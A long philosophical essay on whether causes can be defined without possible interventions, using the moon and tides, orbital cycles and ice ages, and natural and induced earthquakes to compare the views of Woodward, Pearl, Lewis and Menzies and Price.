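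Tides are larger when the moon is closer, by about the amount theory predicts. Researchers split a harbor's tide record into regular waves, each with its own period. The main lunar wave has a period of 12.42 hours, and theory predicts a second wave, with a period of 12.66 hours, that represents the effect of the moon's changing distance. The two waves fall into step every 27.55 days, the time between the moon's closest approaches to Earth. Given the shape of the moon's orbit, the second wave should be about 19 percent as high as the first. Harbors with very different tides come close to this figure, with 19 percent at Hilo, 20 percent at Eastport, and 21 percent at San Francisco and Kodiak, Alaska.

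The comparison between perigee and apogee works because the two sets of days are exchangeable. The moon's distance does not depend on the weather or on conditions in the sea. Its effect could be confused with that of the moon's phase, but perigee comes every 27.55 days and full moon every 29.53, so over the years perigee falls at every phase. The sun's distance makes a poorer comparison because the Earth is closest to the sun around January 2 every year, so comparing January's sea levels with July's would also compare winter with summer.

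The data cover distances from about 363,000 to 405,000 km, so positivity fails for a moon at 768,000 km or no moon at all. For those rows of the table we rely on the law of gravity, which has passed many tests elsewhere. A good record of predicting tides would not be enough by itself to establish the moon's effect. A harbor's tide table takes the periods of the waves from astronomy but their heights from past measurements in that harbor, so it could be accurate even if nobody knew how the moon affects the sea.

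### Does it matter how the moon's pull changes?

The article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the claim that the moon's gravitational attraction causes the tides. According to the article, Pearl's approach lets us imagine setting the attraction to another value and work out the new tides from Newton's theory, without specifying whether the moon's mass or its distance has changed. This looks like the problem with the cyclists' hilly and flat routes, because changing the moon's mass and changing its distance are two versions of the treatment "half the tidal force".

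But in tidal theory, all versions of "half the tidal force" have the same effect, because the moon's mass and distance enter the formula only as M/d³. A moon of half the mass at its present distance has the same tidal force as the present moon at 484,000 km, and either one gives a tide of 27 cm on the ideal ocean. Consistency holds for "half the tidal force" because we know that the outcome does not depend on which version is chosen.

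Halving the moon's tidal force has the same effect however it is done, provided the change does nothing else to the sea. Moving the moon out to 484,000 km would halve the force, but the moon would also move more slowly, taking about 39 days to go around the Earth instead of 27. High water would then come every 12.28 hours instead of every 12.42. This would make no difference to the ideal ocean, which adjusts at once, but a real basin amplifies some rhythms more than others, so the tide at Eastport would not be exactly what a lighter moon in the present orbit would produce. "Half the tidal force" is therefore well defined for the ideal ocean and very nearly so for a real one, and specifying the interval between high waters removes most of the remaining ambiguity.

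### The Earth's orbit and the ice ages

The Earth's orbit is another cause that nobody can alter, and its effects are much harder to calculate. Three features of it change slowly. The tilt of the Earth's axis (obliquity) rises and falls over about 41,000 years. The season in which the Earth is closest to the sun shifts around the calendar over about 21,000 years (precession). The orbit becomes more and less elliptical over about 100,000 years (eccentricity), which strengthens or weakens the effect of precession. In the early twentieth century Milutin Milankovitch calculated how these cycles alter the sunlight at each latitude, and proposed that ice sheets start to grow when summer sunlight in the north is too weak to melt the winter's snow.

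According to *Milankovitch theory in the Earth System* (Hain and Sigman, 2026), sunlight at 65° north on midsummer's day averages about 480 watts per square meter, and changes in Earth's orbit can reduce it by up to 65. If snow then lasts through the summer, the ground absorbs 39 watts less because of the orbit and 96 watts less because snow reflects more light than bare soil. More than two thirds of the loss therefore comes from the land's response. The climate has many such responses, so nobody has a formula for ice like the tidal formula 2GMR/d³.

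The evidence is mainly in the timing. Astronomers can calculate the past positions of the planets, and according to Imbrie and Imbrie's *Modeling the Climatic Response to Orbital Variations*, they know the orbital changes with great precision for several million years. Hays, Imbrie and Shackleton (1976), in *Variations in the Earth's Orbit*, used this to test the orbital theory of the ice ages, the only one of the many explanations then available that predicted how often the ice should come and go. They used two cores of mud from the floor of the southern Indian Ocean, which together covered 450,000 years. The oxygen in fossil shells shows how much water was held in ice, and the remains of other tiny organisms show how warm the sea was.

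The team found that the climate record varies mainly at periods of about 23,000, 42,000 and 100,000 years, which account for about 10, 25 and 50 percent of the variation, respectively. The first two periods match precession and tilt. This match already appeared when the team assumed that mud had built up at a constant rate, so it did not depend on adjusting the dates to fit. They concluded that orbital changes are the "fundamental cause" of the ice ages, and deliberately left open how the orbit acts on the ice.

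The orbital explanation is weakest for the 100,000-year cycle, the largest in the climate record, because eccentricity hardly changes the total sunlight the Earth receives. Hays and colleagues suggested that the ice does not respond in proportion to the sunlight, perhaps because ice sheets melt faster than they grow. The question is still open. Zhang, Huang and colleagues, in *100-kyr climate cycles caused by 2.4-Myr eccentricity-modulated carbon cycles*, link the cycle to precession, whose effect eccentricity strengthens and weakens, rather than to tilt. Hain and Sigman mention that the climate might swing at about this period by itself. They also note that the last ice age cooled the whole planet, which changes in northern sunlight cannot explain without the effects of the oceans and carbon dioxide.

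If the 100,000-year swing is internal to the climate, ice ages would still have happened under an orbit that never changed, but at other times. The orbit would then be a cause of their dates but not of their existence. The match in timing between the orbit and the ice ages is very good evidence that the orbit affects when they happen, but much weaker evidence that it causes them to happen at all.

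Barker, Lisiecki and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct roles for precession, obliquity and eccentricity in Pleistocene 100kyr glacial cycles*, make the claim about dates far more specific. They compared the shape of each warming in the record with the positions of the cycles, and found that precession has more influence on when the ice starts to retreat and tilt has more influence on when it returns. Under their rule, an ice age ends at the first qualifying precession peak after each low point in eccentricity. A precession peak (a time when northern summers are strongest) qualifies if it begins building while the tilt is increasing, or within 2,000 years of when the tilt starts to increase. Of the 45 precession peaks in the past 950,000 years, 25 qualify, and the rule picks out the 10 that ended an ice age.

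The team derived the rule from the same ice ages that it fits, and included the 2,000-year allowance to accommodate one awkward case. The fit is therefore less impressive than it would be for ice ages nobody had yet examined. The rule also fails for ice ages more than 900,000 years ago. But climate models separately support the idea behind it. In these models, a very large ice sheet that reaches far south can collapse after quite a small increase in summer sunlight. Such models are the nearest thing researchers have to an experiment on the orbit, because researchers can change one cycle in them and leave the others alone.

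Barker and colleagues use the same relationships to estimate that, without human emissions of carbon dioxide, the ice would be returning at its fastest rate within the next 11,000 years. They do not expect this to happen while carbon dioxide stays above its preindustrial level, so nobody is likely to observe this potential outcome.

Their results also show how consistency can fail for a cause that seems as definite as the moon's pull. Many studies summarize the orbit by the summer sunlight at 65° north, but the same value can come from a large tilt or from a close approach to the sun in June. Barker and colleagues point out that tilt matters more at high latitudes, where ice sheets begin, and precession matters more farther south, where the largest ice sheets end. Two orbits with equal summer sunlight at 65° north can therefore melt different amounts of ice, so the effect of that sunlight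 has no single size unless the orbital change that produced it is specified.

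## The moon and the tides: whether an impossible intervention can define a cause

Pearl (2009), in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, the lecture that closes his book *Causality*, uses the tides to explain what understanding something means. Nobody can control the moon, but with the theory of gravity we can work out what would happen to the tides if a meteor hit the moon, or if gravity suddenly became half as strong. We can also be confident that nothing people ordinarily do on Earth will make much difference. Pearl thinks this is why we feel in control of things we understand, even when we have no means of controlling them.

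For Pearl, a cause is something that other things respond to. In *Causation without Manipulation* (Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, 2015), he describes building a structural causal model by taking each variable in turn and asking which of the others it responds to. The height of the sea responds to the moon's pull, so the model gets an arrow from the pull to the sea without anyone having to think about manipulating the moon. Manipulation comes in only later, when someone sets a variable in the finished model.

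James Woodward holds that X causes Y only if there is a possible intervention on X that would change Y, and he sets strict conditions for what counts as an intervention. The moon is an awkward case for him because it seems that nothing could move it and meet those conditions.

### What counts as an intervention

Woodward's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a barometer, whose needle falls before a storm but does not cause it, because low air pressure causes both. Suppose that over 200 days the pressure is low on 60, with storms on 48 of those, and high on 140, with storms on 14. If the needle follows the pressure exactly, storms come on 80 percent of the days when it reads low and 10 percent of the days when it reads high.

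Suppose someone disconnects the barometer from the air and tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to turn the needle to low or high. Each reading then falls on about half of the low-pressure days and half of the high-pressure days. There are about 24 + 7 = 31 storms on the 100 or so days when the needle reads low, and about the same number on the days when it reads high. The needle's reading is no longer associated with storms, so the needle does not cause them.

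The coin toss works because it meets four conditions, which Woodward labels M1 to M4. Here X is the needle and Y is the storm.

- M1: The intervention alone determines X. If the air pressure still nudged the needle after someone had turned it, some of the old association would remain.
- M2: The intervention does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. Lowering the needle by somehow lowering the air pressure over the whole county would fail, since that would bring storms whatever the needle did.
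- M3: Nothing that affects Y by another route brings the intervention about. An experimenter who checked a second barometer before turning the needle would recreate the 80 and 10 percent.
- M4: The other causes of Y stay as they were, apart from any that lie on the path from the intervention through X to Y. The test would mislead if a warm front happened to arrive whenever the coin came up heads.

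A natural event can meet these conditions, and an experimenter's freely chosen action can fail to meet them. *Intervening on time derivatives* (Friend, 2021) sets out Woodward's definitions in full and shows that an intervention on X is always defined "with respect to" a particular Y. Turning the needle by hand may count as an intervention with respect to storms but not with respect to fingerprints on the glass.

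### Moving the moon

Let X be the moon's tidal pull and Y the height of the tide. A natural event might change X. For example, a heavy body might pass through the solar system and drag the moon into a wider orbit. But the body would also pull on the sea directly, which would violate M2.

Using another massive body to move the moon could badly distort an estimate of the moon's effect, because that body would raise tides too. The moon raises a tide of 54 cm on the ideal ocean, and a body of the same mass 484,000 km from Earth would raise one of 27 cm. Suppose this body has pulled the moon far enough away to reduce the lunar tide to 40 cm. When the two bodies line up, the combined tide is 67 cm. Anyone who attributed the whole 13 cm increase to the moon would conclude that a weaker lunar pull makes the tides bigger.

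A lighter body passing closer to the moon would disturb the sea much less, but anything with enough mass to shift the moon also pulls on the sea. Rockets would not solve the problem, because their fuel has mass. Waiting until the passing body had gone would not quite be enough either, because it would also have changed the Earth's orbit, and so the sun's tide. Woodward accepts that there may be no physically possible process that changes the moon's pull without affecting the tides in some other way.

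If a cause must be something on which an intervention is physically possible, then the moon does not cause the tides, which nobody believes. Strandin (2020), in *Taking Control*, considers how a theory based on manipulation can handle the gravity of planet-sized bodies. A defender of such a theory could count "if someone manipulated the moon, the tides would change" as true because nobody ever manipulates the moon, but then anything we cannot manipulate would cause everything. She could call the claim meaningless. She could require only that people can manipulate other causes of the same type, such as the lead balls whose attraction physicists measure in laboratories, much as agency theories do for earthquakes. Or she could insist, as Woodward does, that an intervention on the moon is possible in some wider sense.

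### Is it enough to know what would happen?

Woodward argues that what matters is whether we can use a well-grounded theory to work out reliably what would happen. Newton's theory gives the tide for a moon at any distance, even though nothing could put the moon there without disturbing the sea. Physicists routinely reason this way. In the notes to his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, Woodward mentions the point impulse, a blow that delivers all its force in an instant. Presumably no real blow does this, but the mathematics is sound, and physicists use it to work out how a system would respond.

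In his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, Woodward put the requirement more loosely, counting an intervention as possible if it is logically or conceptually possible for some process to meet the conditions. *Interventionism: Don't believe the hype!* argues that this definition counts far too many things as causes. Birth control pills do not cause epilepsy, but there is no contradiction in a world where people start taking the pill through a perfectly surgical intervention and epilepsy follows. An intervention on the pill that changes epilepsy is therefore possible, so the definition counts the pill as a cause. In the same way, one can imagine a world where moving the moon changes the price of bread.

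The obvious repair is to ask what would happen given how our world works, which the later version does by appealing to established theory. No established theory links the moon to the price of bread. But *Interventionism* points out that if laws of nature have to settle the matter, the interventionist theory loses one of its attractions, which was explaining causation without them. It is also odd to make the possibility of an intervention depend on which theories people have. Kepler was right about the cause when he proposed in 1609 that the moon attracts the sea, although nobody could then have calculated the tide for a more distant moon. Woodward's test is more convincing if it requires only that the question had an answer in 1609, even though nobody could work it out before Newton.

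This raises the suspicion that Newton's law alone gives the answer and the intervention adds nothing. Reutlinger (2012), in *Getting Rid of Interventions*, presents a dilemma. If interventions need only be logically possible, we can leave them out of an account of what causal claims mean, and Woodward's theory becomes an ordinary theory about what would have happened otherwise. If we keep them, they give wrong answers. The claim that we can leave them out seems too strong. Newton's law alone does not settle whether to include the visitor's 27 cm when we calculate the effect of a weaker moon. M2 and M4 do, because they require us to leave the visitor out and keep the sun where it is. They serve here as rules for a calculation, so the intervention never has to be carried out.

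### Setting the moon's pull, and setting the tide

Pearl reaches the same number without looking for any process that moves the moon. In a comment on Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, he writes that setting a variable has "truly nothing" to do with interventions in the real world. He compares it to taking a partial derivative of a set of equations, which is well defined whether or not the equations describe an engine.

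The visitor fits easily into a model of this kind. Let T be the tide in centimeters, M the moon's contribution and B the visitor's, and suppose that

M = 54 − 0.52B

T = M + B.

With the visitor present, B is 27, M is 40 and T is 67. To find the effect of the moon alone, we replace the first equation with M = 40 and leave B at zero, which gives T = 40. When a real event disturbs several things at once, Pearl advises finding out which mechanisms it disturbs and representing them all in the model. If we cannot, he calls its effect undefined until we have a more detailed model. So M2 doesn't prevent us from defining the moon's effect, and it matters only when we want to predict what an actual visitor would do.

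However, setting a variable in an equation gives the right causal answer only if the equation runs from cause to effect, as Chris Hitchcock shows by turning the tidal equation around. If k is the moon's tidal force as a fraction of its present value, then T = 54k on the ideal ocean, and equally k = T/54. The two equations are algebraically equivalent, but setting T to zero in the second makes the moon's tidal force zero. Nobody thinks that calming the sea would do that.

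Pearl had already made a similar point in his lecture, using a circuit with a multiplier and an adder. The multiplier doubles its input (Y = 2X) and the adder adds one (Z = Y + 1). We can rearrange these equations as X = Y/2 and Y = Z − 1, and the same numbers will satisfy them. But if we set Y to 0 in the original pair, replacing the equation that has Y on the left, Z becomes 1 and X is unaffected. In the rearranged pair, the same operation makes X zero and leaves Z undetermined. Pearl concludes that we need a diagram, or some other source, to know which equation belongs to which variable. Hitchcock's objection therefore succeeds against the view that causation is just plugging in numbers, but Pearl does not hold that view.

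According to Woodward, the tide belongs on the left of the equation because some possible interventions on the moon's pull would change the tides, but no possible intervention on the tides would change the moon's pull.

Intervening on the tides would also affect the moon. The Earth turns faster than the moon orbits it, and with the help of friction its rotation carries the tidal bulges slightly ahead of the moon. The nearer bulge pulls the moon forward along its orbit, which gradually moves it outward. Astronomers bounce laser light off reflectors on the moon and find that it recedes by about 3.8 cm a year. If people could abolish the tides, the moon would almost stop receding. After a million years it would be about 38 km closer than it would otherwise have been, and its tidal force would be about 0.03 percent stronger. Intervening on the tides is more practical than intervening on the moon,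 since tidal power stations already take a little energy out of the tides.

Woodward's reply holds if it refers to particular times. Changing the moon's pull today changes the tides within hours, while changing today's tides leaves today's pull as it is and alters the pull of later years by a minute amount. The equation k = T/54 describes neither effect, since it implies that a sea without tides means a moon without gravity. Interventions give the right size and delay for each effect. Pearl can also represent both by giving the moon's distance next year its own equation, but he has to know about tidal friction before he can write it.

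### Small miracles

Another way to avoid the passing body is to let the moon move for no reason. The philosopher David Lewis explained "if c had not happened, e would not have happened" by comparing imaginary worlds. The statement is true if some world with neither c nor e is more like ours than any world with e but without c. Lewis's rules for judging likeness, in order of importance, are to avoid large and widespread breaches of the laws of nature, to match our world exactly over as much of space and time as possible, and to avoid even small breaches. The most similar world is therefore usually one that matches ours until just before c, when a small "miracle" prevents c, and then follows the ordinary laws.

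A miracle could suddenly put the moon 100,000 km farther out without bringing in another body that would also pull on the sea. Moving the whole moon would be a large miracle, but the idea requires only that the change not affect the sea directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account*, Reutlinger suggests that X causes Y if Y changes when a miracle sets X to a different value, whether or not an intervention on X is possible.

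Woodward showed that Lewis's own rules give the wrong answer in some cases. Suppose that a fall in air pressure lowers the needles of a thousand barometers and brings a storm. To work out what would have happened if none of the needles had fallen, we could imagine a thousand small miracles, one in each barometer, with the pressure and the storm unchanged. But together these make a big miracle, and avoiding big miracles comes first in Lewis's rules. The rules therefore favor a single small miracle that keeps the pressure up. That miracle also prevents the storm, so the rules wrongly imply that the falling needles together caused it.

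Glynn, in *Of Miracles and Interventions*, thinks we can fix this without bringing in interventions, whose definition already contains the idea of a cause. He stipulates that the miracles happen at the events in question, here one in each barometer. But a miracle can have disruptive side effects. In an example of Woodward's, a driver is late because she was in the left lane and missed her exit. If her car miraculously jumps to the right lane, it may startle other drivers, who swerve and block the exit, so she is late anyway. Glynn therefore allows further miracles that hold other actual events fixed, such as the other drivers not swerving.

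Woodward objects that without causal information it is unclear where to put the miracles. This is less of a problem for the barometers than he suggests, because Glynn puts the miracles where and when the needles would have fallen. The direction of causation is a harder problem for Glynn. Reutlinger, in *Can Interventionists be Neo-Russellians*, explains an argument by Adam Elga that relies on the basic laws of motion working equally well forward and backward in time. If we put a small miracle just after an event instead of just before it and follow the laws backward, we get a different past. Lewis had hoped that his rules would exclude this. Glynn excludes it by stipulating that the imagined world matches ours up to the time of the change. A miracle in the sea therefore leaves the moon where it was, so the tides do not cause the moon's pull. This is the right answer, but Glynn acknowledges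 that his rule excludes even the possibility of an effect that comes before its cause.

### Russell's objection

Bertrand Russell would have thought this discussion misguided. In 1913 he argued that advanced sciences such as gravitational astronomy never use the word "cause", and that where bodies attract one another "there is merely a formula". He thought the law of causality survived, like the monarchy, only because people wrongly supposed that it did no harm.

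His point applies well to the moon. If we filmed the moon going around a planet whose ocean has no friction and ran the film backward, everything in it would still obey Newton's laws. The moon and the planet attract each other equally, and we can calculate the past as well as the future from the positions and velocities of everything at one moment. We usually suppose that if A causes B then B does not cause A, and that causes come before their effects, but nothing in the formula corresponds to either idea.

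The philosopher Patrick Suppes replied to Russell that nearly every issue of the *Physical Review* has an article with "cause" or "causality" in its title. This shows that physicists find the word useful, but Russell's claim was about their equations. Pearl concedes that physicists "talk, write, and think one way and formulate physics in another". He explains this by saying that scientists almost never study the whole universe. They pick out a part of it and treat the rest as background, so changes can come into that part from outside. He illustrates this with a drawing by Descartes of an eye and a hand. If we study only the object the hand is holding, the hand causes a ray of light to change its angle, but if we study only the brain, the light causes the hand to move.

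An oceanographer takes the moon's position from an almanac and treats the moon as the cause of the tides. An astronomer who studies the moon's orbit over millions of years has to include the pull of the tidal bulges, so for her the tides make the moon recede. The two do not disagree, because they are studying different effects, and both effects exist regardless of who studies them. Pearl says that the way we divide up the world determines the direction of causation, which makes the direction sound too much like a matter of choice.

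Woodward and others have turned Pearl's explanation into an argument that Russell was right about fundamental physics but wrong about everything else. Biologists and economists study small systems that have surroundings, so something outside the system can intervene. Fundamental physics deals with the whole universe, which has nothing outside it. Reutlinger objects that calling a system open means that outside causes can reach it, so the argument assumes the causes it is supposed to account for. The argument also assumes that interventions affect only the future. Without that assumption, the laws let us calculate a different past from an intervention as easily as a different future.

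He finds more promise in an explanation based on heat and disorder. The laws of motion work the same in both directions of time, but the universe seems to have begun in an extremely orderly state, and from such a beginning disorder is overwhelmingly likely to increase. Some philosophers of physics think that this is also why causes come before effects. Tidal friction is a good example of the process. If the film included friction, running it backward would show the warm seabed giving up its heat to push the water along while the moon spiraled inward. The laws of motion do not forbid this, but it will never happen. Reutlinger thinks that interventionists cannot simply adopt the explanation, because an account of where causes come from in physics does not by itself explain what people mean by "cause", which is what Woodward set out to do.

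### Where setting and possible intervention disagree

Woodward's possible interventions and Pearl's setting agree about the moon. They come apart in a few cases from fundamental physics.

If setting is all that matters, the state of the whole universe now causes its state tomorrow, since we can imagine today's state being different and calculate tomorrow's from the laws. Yet Pearl himself says that if we include the whole universe, "the manipulator and the manipulated lose their distinction" and causality disappears. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, he seems to rely here on a stronger idea of intervention than setting. Reutlinger replies that we can always imagine one extra particle coming in from outside and changing the speed of another. That universe would no longer be ours, but Woodward's book required only logical possibility. Hitchcock's objection also applies,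 since we can calculate yesterday's state from today's in the same way. Neither side clearly wins, and little in practical science depends on the dispute.

General relativity is a more instructive case, because it is our best theory of why the moon raises tides. Einstein's field equations relate the matter and energy in a region to its geometry, which physicists describe with a quantity called the metric. It is tempting to say that the matter causes the geometry. For a fluid, however, the matter side of the equations is

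T^μν = (ρ + p/c²) u^μ u^ν + p g^μν,

where ρ is the density, p the pressure, u the fluid's velocity, c the speed of light and g the metric. The geometry is already part of the description of the matter. We cannot change the matter first and see what happens to the geometry, so nothing could meet M1 to M4, and Woodward concludes that the relation is arguably a law but not a causal one. On the setting view it comes out as causal.

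Einstein's field equations imply that matter cannot simply vanish, so we cannot use them to work out what the sea would do if the moon disappeared at noon, as we can with Newton's theory. To ask about a missing moon in Einstein's theory, we have to imagine an Earth that never had one, or whose moon went somewhere else. The moon still counts as a cause of the tides, because a claim about the tides concerns where the moon is and how high the water stands, and we can specify one without the other.

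Some everyday variables also cannot change separately. A speed gun responds to a car's velocity and not to its distance. But Friend points out that nobody can change the car's velocity over a stretch of road while holding its position at what it would have been. This makes it hard to show, under Woodward's conditions, that velocity affects the reading. Friend would relax the conditions so that an intervention may affect more than its target, as long as the experimenter coordinates it with other interventions. This seems reasonable for the moon too, because nobody could change its distance without changing how long it takes to complete an orbit.

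Entangled particles provide the best evidence for Woodward's stricter standard. Physicists can prepare two particles whose spins are always opposite when measured along the same axis, however far apart the particles are. If we set one spin to "up" and apply this rule, the other is "down". On the setting view, one spin therefore causes the other, and Woodward's article reports that theories like Lewis's seem to have the same consequence. But an experimenter cannot choose which result a measurement gives. She can flip the first particle with a magnetic field, but that changes the rule connecting the pair, and measurements on the second particle still give up half the time and down half the time. She therefore cannot use one particle to control the other, and most physicists would say that neither spin causes the other, though philosophers still argue about it.

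Woodward applies the same test here as he did to the moon, asking what established theory implies about a surgical change. Newton's theory implies that changing the moon's pull would alter the tides, while quantum theory implies that flipping one particle would not change the results for the other.

### One test among several

Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, accuses interventionists of operationalism, the mistake of defining a concept by one way of testing for it. A thermometer is a good test of temperature, but the sun's core has a temperature even though no thermometer would survive there. Cartwright thinks interventionists similarly refuse to speak of causes in some situations only because their test does not work there, even when those situations are just like the ones where it does.

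This would be a fair complaint about a theory that required interventions to be physically possible. Such a theory would accept that a magnet causes a nail to move but deny that the moon causes the sea to move, though the moon differs mainly in being too big to handle. Woodward replies that, on his view, a causal claim is true or false whenever there is a fact about what an intervention would do, even if nobody could perform it. Researchers can also learn what it would do without intervening. For example, the moon's distance changes naturally over each month, which provides good evidence about its effect on the tides.

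Cartwright also complains that the theory recognizes only one mark of a cause when there are several, such as contact between cause and effect, or a transfer of energy from one to the other. Woodward admits that it has a single criterion and asks for a case where it clearly gives the wrong answer. Newton's theory of gravity is a useful test, because in it the moon acts on the sea instantly, across empty space, with nothing passing between them. If a cause must be connected to its effect by a continuous process, then the moon would not have caused the tides had Newton been right. On Woodward's criterion it would have, which seems the better verdict. Physicists now think that changes in gravity travel at the speed of light, so the two criteria no longer conflict over the moon.

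The charge of circularity is harder to dismiss, since each of the four conditions refers to causes. Woodward accepts that he cannot explain causation to someone who has no idea of it. He argues that the circle is harmless, because to check whether an event is an intervention on the moon's pull, we need to know whether the event affects the sea by another route, but we don't need to know whether the moon's pull affects the sea. Strandin argues that the circle is vicious and that Woodward's conditions cannot define what a cause is. He would keep part of the theory as an account of how we learn about causes by intervening, and treat "cause" as an empirical notion that we can use without defining it. If he is right, an impossible intervention on the moon can still specify which comparison "the effect of the moon" refers to, but it does not explain what it is for the moon to have an effect.

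## Earthquakes: causes mostly beyond human reach

Woodward defined an intervention without mentioning human beings, and he accepted that his definition was circular because its four conditions mention causes. In an earlier paper, *Causation as a Secondary Quality* (1993), the philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price kept the human agent and hoped to avoid the circularity. On their agency theory, A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective means for a free agent to bring about B. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright had tied causation to human action in a similar way in 1971.

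Menzies and Price discuss a hard case for their own account, the claim that friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake. The case is hard because no agent can push a continental plate.

### Causation as something agents know from practice

Menzies and Price call a means effective if it raises the probability of the result when the agent freely chooses it. Freely choosing to turn a barometer's needle to low does not make a storm more likely, so the needle is not a cause of the storm.

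Menzies and Price argue that the definition isn't circular, even though "bringing about" sounds like another phrase for "causing". We can teach a child what "looks red" means by showing her tomatoes and fire engines, without first defining any color. Similarly, they argue, we can learn what bringing something about is with no prior idea of a cause, because everyone has achieved one thing by doing another since early childhood.

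Even if free choice explains where the idea of causation comes from, it does not always separate causes from non-causes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward describes an experimenter who freely gives patients a useless drug. Being treated encourages the patients and more of them recover, so recovery is correlated with taking the drug even though the drug doesn't cause it. To exclude this case, we have to require that the experimenter's act affect recovery only through the drug, which is itself a causal condition.

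### The San Francisco earthquake

Menzies and Price considered the claim that if an agent could move the tectonic plates, she could produce earthquakes. They rejected it because the conditions that let her try might also remove or hide the effect, much as a body that moved the moon would also disturb the sea.

Menzies and Price appealed to resemblance. When an agent can achieve one thing by doing another, they say, this is because of certain intrinsic features of the situation, which we can describe without mentioning causes. If we find the same features where no agent can act, we may infer that the same causal relation holds there. Seismologists build artificial simulations of moving plates, in which an agent can make the plates slip. The San Francisco earthquake resembles these simulations in the essential respects, so we can say that the plates caused it.

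Woodward objects that small models often fail to "scale up", because a process too weak to notice in a laboratory may dominate at a scale of many kilometers. Seismologists face this difficulty too. *Activating a Natural Fault Zone in the Swiss Alps*, which describes an underground laboratory, mentions several processes, such as the healing of a fault after it slips, that are easy to study in rock samples but often impossible to make out in natural earthquakes. A model therefore has to resemble the plates in the right respects. Woodward thinks this can only mean that the same causal processes operate in both, in which case Menzies and Price would be using causation to explain what causation is.

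Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, replies that Woodward has the same problem. We all believe that there are causes inside the sun and in distant galaxies, where nobody will ever intervene. If we believe this because those places resemble ours in non-causal ways, or because of some general principle, such as that the laws are the same everywhere, then Menzies and Price can use the same resemblance or principle. Price accepts that such an inference can go wrong and would then need correcting.

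This explains well how we know about remote causes, but Woodward was also asking what claims about them mean. He never promised to define causation in non-causal terms, so he can consistently appeal to "the same causal processes". The 1993 paper was meant to provide something like such a definition. Price has now given up that aim and describes his project as "philosophical anthropology", an explanation of why creatures like us came to talk about causes. Our ancestors had to be agents to acquire the concept of causation, but they did not need a concept of agency first, so the account is not circular. However, the theory no longer tells us what it is for moving plates to cause an earthquake, a question Price thinks was the wrong one to ask.

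He still thinks there were causes before there were people. We apply our own color concepts to the past when we say that sunsets were red before anyone could see them, and we can apply our concept of cause to prehistoric earthquakes in the same way. But he thinks the direction of causation depends partly on us. Agents who experienced time in reverse would call our effects causes, just as people across a border call us foreigners. Even if he is right, this makes no difference to seismologists, because all human agents experience time in the same direction.

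### Turning earthquakes on and off

People can control the causes of some earthquakes. In 1962 small earthquakes began near Denver after the US Army started pumping waste fluid into a deep well, and they nearly stopped after the pumping ended in 1966. The well was too close to the city for an experiment, so researchers from the US Geological Survey went to an oil field at Rangely, where the operator had been injecting water since 1957 to force out more oil. *An Experiment in Earthquake Control at Rangely, Colorado* (Raleigh, Healy and Bredehoeft, 1976) describes how they turned earthquakes there on and off.

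The team calculated how much fluid pressure it should take to set off an earthquake. A fault slips when the stress pushing its two sides past each other, τ, is greater than the friction holding them. Friction depends on how hard the rock presses the sides together, S, but fluid in the fault at pressure P carries part of that load. The fault therefore slips when

τ > μ(S − P),

where μ is the coefficient of friction. The team measured the stresses in the rock and calculated that τ was 72 bars and S was 342 bars. Laboratory tests on samples of the local sandstone gave μ = 0.81. At the field's original fluid pressure of 170 bars, the friction comes to 0.81 × 172, or about 139 bars, and the fault should hold. At 280 bars the friction is only about 50 bars, and it should slip. The dividing line is P = S − τ/μ, which is about 253 bars with these rounded figures. The team's own figure was 257.

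Between 1969 and 1973 the team raised and lowered the pressure by pumping water into four wells and letting it flow back out. The team first published its calculation in 1972, so the last three rows of the table are the best test of it.

| Period | Fluid pressure (bars) | Earthquakes per month within 1 km of the wells |
|---|---|---|
| October 1969 to November 1970 | rising from 235 to 275 | 28 |
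| November 1970 to May 1971 | falling to 203 | about 1 |
| After pumping resumed in May 1971 | raised to 265, later declining | fewer than 1 |
| October 1972 to January 1973 | rising from 257 to 275 | 6 |
| January to April 1973 | about 280 | 26 |
| After 6 May 1973 | water flowing back out | 0 |

The earthquakes stopped within a day of the last change. It would be a remarkable coincidence if a natural process had matched the timing of the pumping. But in 1971 the pressure rose above the calculated 257 bars with hardly any earthquakes, so that figure was only roughly right.

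The team also checked whether the water caused the earthquakes by another route. Large differences in pressure across the oil field could have strained the rock directly, but then the two sides of the fault would have moved opposite to the directions observed. Woodward's conditions require this kind of check.

The Rangely experiment also bears on the objection about scale. The fault zone was 10,000 to 100,000 times larger than the laboratory samples, yet the friction measured on the samples gave approximately the right pressure. The calculation used stress, friction and pressure, which a physicist can measure without deciding what causes what, and this helps Menzies and Price's case. But the team knew which quantities to compare only because they had a theory of what makes faults slip, and the full-size experiment showed that the theory left out nothing important. Woodward seems right that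 the resemblance between the samples and the fault has to be causal, and Price that we can get evidence for it in the ordinary way.

### Industrial earthquakes

Oil companies have since unintentionally triggered far more earthquakes than the Rangely team did. Oklahoma had 888 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more in 2015, mainly because companies were disposing of wastewater in a deep rock formation. The state's regulator made them fill the bottoms of some wells with cement, so that the water entered at a shallower level. Earthquakes then became less frequent, partly because falling oil production reduced the amount of wastewater. Robert Skoumal and colleagues used statistical models to separate this effect from that of the cement, and estimated that without the cement the 2024 earthquake rate would have been about 4.4 times higher (Seismological Society of America, *Plugged Wells and Reduced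 Injection Lower Induced Earthquake Rates in Oklahoma*, 2024).

The cause of a single earthquake is harder to find. In November 2022 a magnitude 5.6 earthquake struck near Reno, in northern Alberta, and the provincial energy regulator at first called it natural. After another of magnitude 5.1 in March 2023, the regulator blamed a well that was putting wastewater into rock about 1.9 km down. *Detailed Seismological Observations from the ML 5.6 Reno Earthquake Sequence* (Verdon, Boeckx and colleagues, 2026) locates 881 mostly small earthquakes that followed the first large one. Nearly all lay on a single fault, between 3.7 and 7 km below the surface. Their timing was related to the operation of a different, shallower well, not the one the regulator had blamed. The paper also maps a crack through which pressure from the shallower well could have traveled downward. This is good evidence, but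 it is weaker than the evidence from Rangely because nobody switched the wells on and off to test it.

### From induced earthquakes to natural ones

The regulator's change of mind suggests that an induced earthquake can look just like a natural one. But induced earthquakes are generally imperfect models of natural ones. *Large magnitude events unlikely in induced earthquake sequences* (2026) compares sequences from around the world and finds that in about half of them, large earthquakes are rarer than the usual model predicts.

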